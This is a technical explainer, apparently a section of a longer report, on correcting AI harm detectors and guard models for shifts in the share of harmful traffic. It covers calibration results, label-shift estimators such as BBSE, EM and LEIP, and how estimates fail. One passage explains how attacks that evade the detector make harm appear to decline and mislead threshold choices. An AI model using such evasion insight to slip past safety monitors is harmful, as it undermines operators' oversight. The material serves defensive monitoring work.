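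Figures from different platforms are much harder to compare. Three early partners tested the classifier. SafetyKit reported that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The other two reported the outcomes of flags. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, while invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Because these two companies counted different things, we can infer little about the classifier from the gap between their figures. Even if they had counted the same thing at the same threshold, an eightfold difference in the odds of abuse among their uploads would have been enough to produce that gap.

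OpenAI's card also gives a reason to doubt that a change in the harmful share will be pure prior shift. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The signal's overall TPR therefore depends on which children appear in the images. Suppose the TPR is 87% for all other groups combined. If images tagged as Black rise from 10% to 40% of abusive images, the overall TPR falls from 84% to 77%, even though the TPR within each group stays the same. Adjusting the prior can't account for this loss, because the makeup of the harmful class has changed. An operator who expects a new source of harmful traffic should ask whether it will change the mix of harmful content as well as the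 amount.

### Why the scores must be calibrated

The correction treats the score as the true probability of harm at the old share. If the score is wrong, the corrected score will be wrong too, and the error can matter far more. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.99 to a set of inputs of which only 80% are harmful. Correcting the score gives 0.82, while applying the same correction to the true figure of 0.80 gives 0.15. Before the shift, the detector's overconfidence hardly mattered, since either number justified flagging the input. After the shift, the corrected score indicates that an input is probably harmful when it is probably benign.

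Ordinary calibration on the source data is enough to correct for prior shift. The distribution of scores within each class stays the same under prior shift, so the derivation also holds with the score in place of the input. This requirement is weaker than the one for covariate shift because the score doesn't have to be right for each individual input.

The old share π must also be the harmful share of the data used to calibrate the scores, and this data may be neither the training data nor last month's traffic. Hu's benchmark, for example, has roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. If a detector is calibrated on those items, its old prior odds are about 1, and k for traffic that is 0.5% harmful is about 0.005. A score of 0.98 then corresponds to about a 20% chance of harm.

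Guard models, language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, often fail the calibration requirement. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on twelve public datasets. They took each guard's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe". They computed the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. By convention, an error above 10% is poor.

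Every guard's average was above 10%. WildGuard had the lowest average for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. The guards were usually overconfident. On one set of test prompts, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

WildGuard's calibration error rose from 6.3% on the plain harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection for testing attacks on language models, to 34.9% on a HarmBench set of jailbreak prompts. Its F1, which combines precision and TPR into one number, was still 92.8% on the jailbreak set, so a classifier can make good decisions while giving very bad probabilities. An F1 of 92.8% requires at least 87% of decisions to be correct, so overconfidence can explain at most 13 points of the calibration error. This suggests that, if both figures describe the same decisions, WildGuard was mostly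 too unsure of its correct answers, and a fix for overconfidence would make its probabilities worse.

### What quick calibration fixes achieved

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to correct the guards without retraining them. One was temperature scaling, which divides a guard's log-odds by a constant. They used XSTest, a small benchmark, to choose the constant for each guard, then applied it to all the other datasets.

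Contextual calibration needs no labels. The operator gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, treats the output probabilities as bias, and divides them out of the guard's other predictions. WildGuard assigned a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so for this guard the method multiplies the odds of harm by 199. Batch calibration does the same with the guard's average output over a batch of unlabelled inputs.

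The table gives the average calibration error for the six guards that can classify prompts.

| Guard | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
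| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

These gains are small, and none brings a guard near 10%. Temperature scaling did somewhat better on responses, where it lowered the average error of eight of nine guards by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

Contextual and batch calibration both multiply the odds by a constant, as a prior correction does, but their constant isn't based on the actual harmful share. This probably explains their erratic results. Contextual calibration shifted WildGuard's scores so far towards "unsafe" that its error fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Batch calibration moves the average prediction towards an even split between safe and unsafe. It raised WildGuard's error on HarmBench's harmful requests from 6.3% to 30.6%, and Liu and colleagues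 suspect that unequal class shares explain its generally poor results. In live traffic, batch calibration would instead overestimate harm. With a calibrated detector and a harmful share of 0.5%, it would multiply the odds of harm by about 199, as if half of all traffic were harmful.

Temperature scaling worked much better for Hu's general-purpose models. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the most likely reason is that Hu fitted each temperature on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half, so the fitting data resembled the test data. Liu and colleagues also conclude, in slides on their study, that validation data from the same domain give a better temperature.

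Even a well-chosen temperature may not transfer to another language model's output. WildGuard's calibration error on responses to jailbreak prompts ranged from 9.2% for responses written by Qwen to 37.3% for those written by Koala.

The evidence on guards is also getting old. Hu's July 2026 comparison includes four guards, with calibration errors from 7.6% to 17.8%, but all four date from 2024, and three belong to families that Liu and colleagues had already tested. An operator with a newer guard should measure its calibration instead of assuming it is as bad as these or better.

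An operator who only needs the threshold with the lowest expected cost can skip calibration. Prior shift does not change the FPR or TPR at any threshold, so the rates measured on the labelled validation set still apply. The operator can put each threshold's FPR and TPR into the expected-cost formula with the new harmful share and pick the threshold with the lowest result. This works for raw scores on any scale, but it needs enough validation examples to measure a small FPR accurately.

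## Estimating the new share of harmful traffic without labels

The correction in the previous section requires the new harmful share, but the new traffic is unlabelled. Under prior shift, the TPR and FPR keep their validation values, so only a change in the harmful share can change the expected flag rate. The operator can therefore estimate the new share from the observed flag rate.

### Working back from the flag rate

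Flags come from harmful inputs that the detector catches and benign inputs that it flags by mistake. Writing π′ for the new harmful share,

flag rate = π′ × TPR + (1 − π′) × FPR.

Solving for π′ gives

π′ = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Machine learning researchers call this method adjusted classify-and-count. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to a 1966 paper on screening tests.

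In the running example, the detector flags 2,440 of every 100,000 inputs, or 2.44%. The formula gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is the correct share. An operator who used the flag rate as the estimate would overstate the harmful share almost fivefold.

When harm is rare, the estimate is noisy because subtracting the 2,000 flags that benign traffic alone would produce leaves only 440 to base it on. With 10,000 inputs, chance can move the estimate by about 0.35 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 inputs, about one batch in six contains fewer than 20 flags, and the formula returns a negative share, which the operator has to replace with zero. Collecting traffic over a longer period reduces the noise but makes the estimate less current.

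More traffic doesn't help if the validation set was small. Suppose the operator measured the FPR on 2,000 benign examples and found 46 false alarms instead of the expected 40, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The measured FPR would be 2.3%, and the estimated harmful share would drop from 0.5% to 0.16%. An error in the TPR matters much less. If the operator believed the TPR was 80% when it was actually 90%, the estimate would be 0.56%.

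### Several kinds of harm at once

Many detectors sort inputs into several classes, such as benign, cyberattack and self-harm. Lipton and colleagues extend the estimator to this case and call it Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

The operator first builds a confusion matrix C from labelled validation data. Its entry C<sub>ij</sub> is the fraction of examples that belong to class j and receive output i. Let μ<sub>i</sub> be the fraction of new traffic that receives output i, and let w<sub>j</sub> be the new share of class j divided by its old share. Under prior shift,

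μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ.

For the running example, with a validation set that is 10% harmful, the two equations are

0.0244 = 0.09 × w(harmful) + 0.018 × w(benign)

0.9756 = 0.01 × w(harmful) + 0.882 × w(benign).

The solution is w(harmful) = 0.05 and w(benign) = 1.106. Multiplying these weights by the old shares of 10% and 90% gives new shares of 0.5% and 99.5%, as before.

BBSE assumes that the shift is a prior shift, that every class in the new traffic appears in the validation data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the last assumption means that the TPR and FPR differ. With more classes, it can fail in less obvious ways, such as when a detector sorts malware requests and phishing requests into its output categories in the same proportions. The operator then can't tell from the outputs how much there is of each, but can still merge the two classes and estimate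 their combined share. Lipton and colleagues also suggest using the detector's average scores in place of its yes-or-no outputs, which sometimes makes the matrix invertible.

These estimates don't require calibrated scores, which helps because many guard models are badly calibrated. The detector can even be biased or inaccurate, as long as the operator has measured its errors on data it wasn't trained on.

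### What the error bound depends on

Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here ŵ is the estimate of w, n is the number of labelled validation examples, m is the number of unlabelled inputs, k is the number of classes and c is a constant. The smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, σ, measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible.

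If a detector can't tell two classes apart, σ is 0 and the bound is infinite. But σ also depends on the mix of classes in the validation data. For a perfect detector, it equals the share of the rarest class. In the running example σ is 0.09, close to the 0.10 a perfect detector would have. If half the validation examples were harmful, the same detector would have a σ of 0.43, and 1/σ² would fall from 124 to 5. The theorem also requires n to exceed 80 log n / σ², which is about 116,000 labelled examples with the original mix and about 3,500 when half are harmful. Bounds of this kind are conservative, so actual errors can be acceptable with far less data.

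The two terms in the second bracket are the errors from the labelled and unlabelled samples. These errors add, so more traffic can't make up for a small validation set. The factor ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, reflects the size of the shift. It is about 1.2 when the harmful share falls from 10% to 0.5%, but about 400 when it rises from 0.5% to 10%, because the operator must then learn about a class that is common in the new traffic from only a few validation examples.

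Lipton and colleagues recommend a validation set with equal numbers from each class when nothing is known about future traffic. An operator who already knows that harm is rare should probably include more benign examples than harmful ones. When harm is rare, the estimate depends mostly on the FPR, as the example with 46 false alarms showed, so extra benign examples improve it more than extra harmful ones.

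Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and simulated shifts by resampling the classes. On MNIST, as the amount of data grew, BBSE's error fell faster than the error of an older method that compares the images themselves. The older method also became too slow beyond about 8,000 examples.

Inverting the matrix can turn small counting errors into large errors in the weights. In 2019, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed a variant, Regularized Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS), which penalizes weights far from 1. The penalty pulls the estimate towards the old shares, which adds some bias but reduces noise. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2020), Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar compared RLLS with BBSE on retinal photographs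 graded for diabetic eye disease. They resampled the photographs to raise the healthy share from 73% to 90%. With 500 labelled images, the median squared error of the weights was 0.319 for BBSE and 0.051 for RLLS. With 1,500 images, the errors fell to 0.049 and 0.025.

### The expectation–maximisation method

BBSE in its basic form treats a score just above the threshold like a score of 0.99. The procedure that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* uses the scores themselves. It is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

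1. Correct every score to the current estimate of the harmful share, using the prior-correction formula.
2. Average the corrected scores, and take the result as the new estimate.

The operator starts from the old share and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose an operator calibrated a detector on data that were half harmful, and the detector now gives five new inputs scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first round uses the old share, so the correction leaves the scores unchanged, and their average, 0.42, becomes the new estimate. In the second round the operator multiplies each input's original odds by 0.42/0.58, which lowers the average to 0.37. In the third round the operator multiplies the original odds by 0.37/0.63.

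| Original score | Round 1, assumed share 50% | Round 2, assumed share 42% | Round 3, assumed share 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Average (new estimate) | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The estimate keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts and settles at about 29%. The plain average of 42% was too high because each score still assumed that half of all inputs were harmful. (A real estimate would of course need thousands of inputs.)

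The final figure is the maximum likelihood estimate, the harmful share that makes the observed scores most probable. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a lesser peak. The method needs no retraining and has no settings to tune, and each round takes one pass through the scores.

In an early real-world test, Latinne et al. (2001) applied the procedure to a logistic regression model that labelled maps from remote-sensing data, and reported a 5.8% increase in the classification rate.

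### Why EM needs calibrated scores

The EM method treats each score as a probability, so miscalibration biases the estimate. Suppose a detector gives every input a score of either 0.9 or 0.1. On balanced validation data, 80% of the inputs that score 0.9 are harmful, and so are 20% of those that score 0.1, so calibrated scores would be 0.8 and 0.2.

The harmful share then falls to 10%. The detector gives the high score to 80% of harmful inputs and 20% of benign ones, or 26% of all traffic. EM treats the scores as calibrated, so it uses rates of 90% and 10% instead of 80% and 20%. At those rates, 26% of traffic would get the high score if the harmful share were 20%, so EM estimates 20%, twice the true share. With scores of 0.8 and 0.2, it would have estimated 10%.

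Garg, Wu and colleagues derive a general formula for this kind of case in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020). The error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift. If the harmful share in the example had stayed at 50%, the estimate would have been correct, so an operator can't validate the method by checking that it returns the right answer on unshifted data.

Temperature scaling, the usual quick fix, often isn't enough. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature. If only 20% of the inputs that score 0.5 are harmful, no temperature can correct this. Alexandari and colleagues use bias-corrected temperature scaling, which also adds a constant for each class. With two classes it is the same as Platt scaling, an older method that fits

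corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

on labelled validation data. The constant b can move scores up or down as a group, which matters because EM works with averages.

They also recommend using the average calibrated score on the validation data as the old share, instead of the fraction labeled harmful. If the scores average 12% on data that are 10% harmful, and the operator enters 10%, EM will estimate a rise in the harmful share even when traffic hasn't changed. Platt scaling makes this choice mostly irrelevant, because fitting b by maximum likelihood makes the two figures agree on the data used for fitting.

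The table gives Alexandari and colleagues' median squared errors for the weights. The CIFAR-10 test used 8,000 validation images and a severe random shift in the shares of the ten classes. The retinal tests used 1,500 validation images and moved the healthy share from 73% to either 90% or 50%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Retinal images, 90% healthy | Retinal images, 50% healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM, uncalibrated | 0.00795 | 0.057 | 0.197 |
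| EM, temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.053 | 0.209 |
| EM, bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.00022 | 0.010 | 0.195 |
| BBSE with average scores, uncalibrated | 0.00092 | 0.026 | 0.434 |

On CIFAR-10, bias correction cut EM's error by a factor of 36, which took EM from far worse than BBSE to about four times better. On the retinal images, the benefit depended on the direction of the shift. Calibration made almost no difference when the healthy share fell to 50%, and EM beat BBSE even without it.

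The retinal photographs are closer to a real application than the CIFAR-10 images, but both shifts were created artificially by resampling. Resampling changes only the class shares, so the prior-shift assumption holds by construction. These results show how well the methods work when their main assumption is true, but an operator can't be sure that it is true of live traffic.

### How the two methods are related

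Garg and colleagues show that BBSE and EM solve the same problem, which is to find the class shares that, combined with each class's outputs on the source data, reproduce the outputs seen in the target data. BBSE matches how often each output label occurs by solving linear equations, while EM matches the whole distribution of calibrated scores by maximising a likelihood.

The EM estimate provably approaches the true shares as traffic accumulates if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix, computed from average scores, is invertible. With more than two classes, calibration must hold for all the class probabilities together, not just for each class separately. With only harmful and benign inputs, ordinary calibration is enough.

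Garg and colleagues point out that BBSE, which seems to avoid the calibration requirement, performs a crude form of calibration when it builds a confusion matrix. In the running example, 83% of flagged validation inputs and 1.1% of unflagged ones are harmful. BBSE in effect replaces each input's score with the percentage for its group. These percentages are correct on average, but they don't distinguish a borderline flag from an obvious one.

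Garg and colleagues tested whether this loss explains BBSE's larger errors by running the maximum likelihood method with only the information in the confusion matrix. It did about as badly as BBSE. With properly calibrated scores, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. They also grouped the scores on artificial data into bins and found that the error fell as the number of bins rose. But those scores were exact probabilities, and with a limited validation set, too many bins would make the calibration unreliable. Their other tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

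The loss can be sizeable for a harm detector too. Suppose that scores follow N(0,1) for benign inputs and N(3,1) for harmful ones, as in the earlier example, and that 0.5% of inputs are harmful. An estimate based on flags at a threshold of 2.33 then needs about twice as much traffic to be as precise as one based on the exact scores. At a threshold of 3, it needs only about a quarter more. The operator can therefore estimate the harmful share from flags at a higher threshold than the one used for blocking or review, if the validation data include enough benign examples to measure the lower FPR.

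EM's greater precision is only useful if the classifier's scores are well calibrated. Garg and colleagues divide EM's error into a part that shrinks as the operator collects more unlabelled traffic and a part that comes from miscalibration, which more traffic doesn't reduce. An operator with a large, representative validation set should probably calibrate the scores and use EM. An operator who can measure the TPR and FPR but doesn't trust the scores is safer with adjusted classify-and-count.

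### Newer estimators

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) try to reduce the dependence on calibration with a method called LEIP. It first counts the predicted labels of the inputs about which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the remaining inputs in order of confidence, adjusts each score for the class shares counted so far, assigns the most likely label and updates the count. Finally, it relabels every input using the resulting shares. Because LEIP counts labels instead of averaging probabilities, the adjusted scores only need to rank the right class first.

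Zhang and colleagues tested LEIP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with artificial shifts. On CIFAR-10, with a severe shift, 2,500 validation images and bias-corrected calibration, LEIP's mean squared error was 0.0021, compared with 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for RLLS. Without calibration, RLLS had the lowest error at 0.0053, followed by LEIP at 0.0126 and EM at 0.0141. LEIP therefore reduces the need for calibration but doesn't remove it.

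Counting predicted labels can also underestimate the harmful share when harm is rare. An input with a 30% chance of being harmful adds 0.3 to EM's total but nothing to LEIP's. In the normal example, if the final pass starts from the correct share of 0.5%, only 0.25% of inputs have a corrected probability above one half, so LEIP would report half the true share. The image classifiers in the tests were accurate enough that this mattered little, but it may matter more for a harm detector whose two classes overlap.

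Zhang and colleagues also used the estimated shares to correct the classifier's predictions. Under severe shift, accuracy rose slightly, but recall (the TPR averaged across classes) fell substantially because the classifier missed more examples of rare classes.

All the methods so far return a single number. In *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, Kimura (2025) treats both the confusion matrix and the new shares as uncertain and computes a probability distribution over them. This gives the operator a range of plausible shares that reflects the size of both samples. The method also assumes that similar classes, such as cars and buses, have similar shares and error patterns, which makes the estimates more stable when each class has few examples.

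On CIFAR-10, the total absolute error in the estimated shares was 0.025, compared with 0.052 for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 0.22, compared with 0.71. The advantage of linking similar classes should mostly disappear when the only classes are harmful and benign. Kimura's main experiments again used artificial shifts. They measured the error of the estimates and the accuracy of the corrected classifier, but not how often the ranges contained the true share.

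A range is still valuable for a harm detector because a single estimate doesn't show how uncertain the corrected scores are. Suppose the detector in the running example flags 244 of 10,000 inputs, and the operator measured its FPR on 2,000 benign examples. The best single estimate of the harmful share is 0.5%, but a simple Bayesian calculation gives a 95% range from almost zero to about 1.3%. An old score of 0.9 means a 29% chance of harm if the share is 0.5%, but a 52% chance if it is 1.3%.

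*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) is a purely theoretical paper that gives finite-sample bounds on the error of the maximum likelihood estimate, including when some of the traffic fits neither class. If a fraction λ of the inputs comes from some other source, the bound on the squared error rises in proportion to λ, no matter what those inputs look like. This helps explain why Saerens and colleagues found EM more robust than the confusion-matrix method in their simulations.

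The guarantee is weak for rare harms, because a bound on the squared error allows an error proportional to the square root of λ. If 1% of traffic is of an unforeseen kind, the bound allows an error of about five percentage points in the harmful share, even before including a constant that increases it. That is ten times the share the operator in the running example is trying to measure.

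## How estimates of the harmful share go wrong

In the running example, the operator subtracts the 2,000 flags per 100,000 inputs that benign inputs should produce, and estimates the harmful share from only the 440 that remain. A few hundred flags added or removed for any other reason therefore look like a change in the harmful share.

Suppose the detector's rates on the new traffic are TPR′ and FPR′, but the operator still uses the old TPR and FPR. The formula from the previous section then returns

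estimate = [π′ × (TPR′ − FPR) + (1 − π′) × (FPR′ − FPR)] / (TPR − FPR).

When harm is rare, 1 − π′ is close to 1, so nearly all of a change in the FPR carries over to the estimate. A change in the TPR scales the estimate up or down. The true share is 0.5% in every row below.

| What goes wrong | Flags per 100,000 inputs | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,440 | 0.50% |
| The FPR on real traffic is 2.5%, not 2% | 2,938 | 1.07% |
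| The FPR on real traffic is 1.5%, not 2% | 1,943 | −0.07%, clipped to 0 |
| The operator measured the FPR as 2.4% by chance | 2,440 | 0.05% |
| A new attack halves the TPR to 45% | 2,215 | 0.24% |

### Errors in the false-positive rate

An FPR of 2.5% instead of 2% more than doubles the estimate. An operator who treats a miss as being as bad as 50 false alarms and minimises expected loss would then lower the threshold from 0.31 to 0.17. The detector would flag even more benign inputs when its FPR had already risen.

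An FPR of 1.5% has a worse effect because it brings the estimated harmful share to zero. Every corrected score then becomes zero, so an automated system that relied on the estimate would stop flagging anything. The FPR only has to fall to 1.56% for this to happen.

Changes of this size are realistic. At the rates Kramár and colleagues measured for their Gemini probe, eight extra security questions in every hundred benign prompts would raise the FPR by half a percentage point. Cunningham and colleagues' two systems refused less production traffic than their thresholds were meant to allow. The same proportional drops would lower the running detector's FPR from 2% to 1.46% or 0.76%, and either would make the estimated harmful share negative.

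Even if the FPR hasn't changed, the operator may have measured it imprecisely. With 1,000 benign validation prompts, an FPR of 2% has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. An error of that size shifts the estimated harmful share by about 0.5 points, as much as the share itself. The operator would need about 100,000 benign prompts to reduce this error to a tenth of the share. More validation data reduces only sampling error, so a million benign prompts from last year's users could still give the wrong FPR for this year's.

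### Evasion that looks like a fall in harm

When a new attack halves the TPR, the detector flags fewer inputs and the estimated harmful share falls from 0.5% to 0.24%, even though just as many people are sending harmful inputs. The prior correction then raises the cost-based threshold from 0.31 to 0.48, which lets still more harmful inputs through.

Using the normal distributions from earlier sections, suppose the attack lowers harmful scores from N(3,1) to N(2,1). The TPR at a raw threshold of 2.33 falls from 75% to 37%, and an estimate of the harmful share based on those flags is again 0.24%. Before the attack, the operator missed 75 harmful inputs per 100,000.

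| Threshold during the attack | Missed harmful inputs | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31, correct for the true share before the attack | 242 | 2,490 | 14,600 |
| 0.48, from the mistaken estimate | 290 | 1,380 | 15,900 |
| 0.16, the cheapest | 189 | 4,520 | 14,000 |

Lowering the threshold would do the least harm, but the estimate leads the operator to raise it. The extra harm is small compared with the damage from the attack itself. The more serious problem is probably that an operator who believes attacks have halved won't look for a new attack.

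Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on how the attack works. If attackers disguise half of all harmful inputs so well that they score like benign ones, the threshold that minimizes loss is 0.44. Raising the threshold is roughly right here, because catching the disguised half would mean flagging a large part of all benign traffic. The scores have exactly the same distribution as if half of the harmful users had left, so no method that uses only the scores can distinguish the two situations, whether it counts flags or fits the whole distribution.

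Partial evasion has the same effect on a smaller scale. If every attacker switched from plain attacks to the narrative versions that Kramár and colleagues tested, an estimate based on their probe's flags would fall by 37%, even though the number of attackers stayed the same.

An operator who holds the FPR to a budget wouldn't move the threshold, but might still use the estimate to report trends or decide how many reviewers to hire.

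### What happens when the assumption is wrong

The estimators in the previous section assume that harmful inputs and benign inputs each keep their distribution of scores. An operator could assume instead that the calibration curve stays the same, so that if 30% of inputs with a certain score used to be harmful, 30% still are. The estimated harmful share is then the average of the calibrated scores.

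The two assumptions can give very different estimates for the same traffic. If 83% of flagged inputs and 1.1% of unflagged ones were still harmful, as in the running example's validation data, the new harmful share would be 2.44% × 0.83 + 97.56% × 0.011, or about 3.1%. That is six times the estimate under prior shift. An estimate made this way could never fall below 1.1%, even if all harmful traffic stopped.

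Wu and Resnick measured how much choosing the wrong assumption distorts the estimate, using simulated data with a known true share. They generated some datasets with stable score distributions within each class and others with a stable calibration curve. Each dataset had 20,000 items, and they used up to 2,000 labelled items to calibrate a strong or a weak classifier. They then estimated the share of positives in a second dataset under each assumption.

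| What really stayed stable | Classifier | True share in new data | Estimate assuming stable classes | Estimate assuming stable calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave good estimates of the harmful share when the assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, its estimates were off by 36 and 65 percentage points, compared with 7 and 3 for the strong classifier.

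The weak classifier's positive and negative scores overlap so much that its estimate can move too little or too much, depending on what the operator assumes. If the operator assumes a stable calibration curve, the estimate stays near the old 20%, because the curve is nearly flat and gives every item a probability close to the old share. If the operator assumes stable classes instead, only an enormous change in the share could explain a moderate change in the scores. Wu and Resnick note that this assumption can push estimates all the way to 0% or 100%.

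A confidence interval doesn't protect against this. The estimate was 98%, with a 95% interval of 92% to 100%, but the true share was 33%. The interval reflected only the sampling error, which was modest, and its calculation relied on the assumption being true. Calibration errors cause similar problems. In the simulations of *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), several methods' estimates became less accurate and their 90% intervals less reliable as miscalibration grew.

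A strong classifier does less to prevent bad estimates of the harmful share when harm is rare. An error of three percentage points is small relative to a true share of 60% but much larger than a true share of 0.5%. The detector in the running example separates the classes well, but its two estimates differ by a factor of six.

### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick also compared the assumptions on real comments about news stories. Crowdworkers labelled about 1,150 comments from each of Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, all posted in August 2021. The researchers used the labels to calibrate Perspective API and then estimated the toxic share for every week of 2022. The average for Twitter/X was 9.39%, which fell between the averages for Reddit and YouTube.

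Assuming stable classes rather than a stable calibration curve changed the weekly estimates by much more than the sampling error, which was small. The stable-class estimates exaggerated every movement in the scores. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit if the classes were assumed to be stable, but more toxic if the calibration curve was.

A change to Perspective API in May 2022 helped show which assumption was better. The new version gave many comments much lower scores, and the researchers recalibrated it on the same labelled comments. Estimated toxicity still dropped sharply that month under the stable-class assumption, but under the stable-calibration assumption it rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter/X. The stable-calibration estimates are more believable, because users probably didn't become much less toxic just as the software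 changed.

This result fits Wu and Resnick's distinction between two ways data can arise. A disease causes symptoms, so it is natural to expect sick patients' symptoms to stay the same when the disease spreads. With toxicity, readers judge text that already exists, so it is more natural to expect the relation between text and label to stay stable. But that doesn't guarantee a stable calibration curve, because different texts can share a score.

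Harm detection has features of both. A person who wants to attack a network writes a prompt for that purpose, so the intention causes the text. A reviewer then labels the text by comparing it with a policy, which means the text causes the label. An operator therefore can't choose the assumption just by reasoning about what causes what.

Wu and Resnick suggest a check that needs no new labels. The operator calibrates two independent classifiers on the same labelled data and estimates the new share with each, under both assumptions. If the two estimates agree under only one assumption, that assumption is more plausible. The check is weaker against attackers, because a disguise that fools one classifier may also fool the other, and the estimates will then agree on the wrong share.

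### How the estimators perform under other shifts

The tests in the previous section changed only the class shares, which guarantees prior shift. González and colleagues used Amazon reviews to create other shifts too. They trained a classifier to separate positive from negative reviews, then estimated the positive share in samples of 500 reviews. To create covariate shift, they changed the mix of book and electronics reviews. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

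| Test | Count positive predictions | Adjusted classify-and-count | Average the scores | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift: the positive share moves by 50 points | 17 | 9 | 16 | 2 to 3 |
| Books rise by half of all reviews, positive share stays at 50% | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Books rise by half of all reviews, positive share falls from 50% to 25% | 7.0 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| Train on electronics only, test on books only, positive share stays at 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 20.0 |
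| Train on books only, test on electronics only, positive share stays at 50% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 11.5 |

EM was among the best methods under prior shift, but it was the worst when a classifier trained only on electronics reviews was applied to book reviews. Its estimates were off by 20 points on average, although the positive share hadn't changed. It treated the unfamiliar scores as a change in the share and corrected for it. In the reverse test, a method that matches histograms of scores did worst, with an error of 15.5 points.

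Averaging the scores makes no correction, so it was the most robust method when only the mix of products changed but did badly whenever the positive share changed. EM still did well when both changed moderately, which is probably more common in live traffic. But an operator can't tell from unlabelled data which row of the table applies, and González and colleagues say there is no general, reliable way to identify the type of shift.

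Even under prior shift, adjusted classify-and-count occasionally made very large errors. These came from training sets in which only 2% of the reviews were positive or only 2% were negative. With so few examples of one class, the TPR or the FPR is hard to measure. In 36 of the 100 worst cases, the estimate was clipped to lie between 0 and 1, and in 46 the difference between TPR and FPR was below 0.05. Harm detectors often have to learn from similarly unbalanced data.

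Another test resembles a surge in one type of harm. González and colleagues treated book and electronics reviews as hidden subtypes and changed only the number of positive book reviews. This changed both the share of positives and the makeup of the positive class. The more sophisticated estimators got worse, and their corrections sometimes increased the error. The simple methods improved, but only because two errors happened to cancel. They normally underestimate a rise in positives, but here the extra positives were of the subtype that the classifier recognised best, which raised their estimates.

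They simulated concept shift by changing how many stars made a review positive. The reviews stayed the same, but each one-star change in the cutoff moved the true share of positive reviews by 20 percentage points. Every method's error grew with the size of the change. This is unavoidable, because a method that uses only the texts gets the same input before and after the change. The running detector would have the same problem if its platform banned lock-picking instructions and requests for them made up 0.5% of traffic. The harmful share would double to 1%, but the flag rate would stay at 2.44% and the estimate at 0.5%.

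Here too, some estimates improved by accident. When the positive share rose from 50% to 75% with the definition of "positive" unchanged, averaging the scores underestimated the new share by about 15 points. Certain changes in the definition made the classifier label too many reviews positive, which offset part of the underestimate. A good result on one past change is therefore weak evidence that an estimator handles such changes well.

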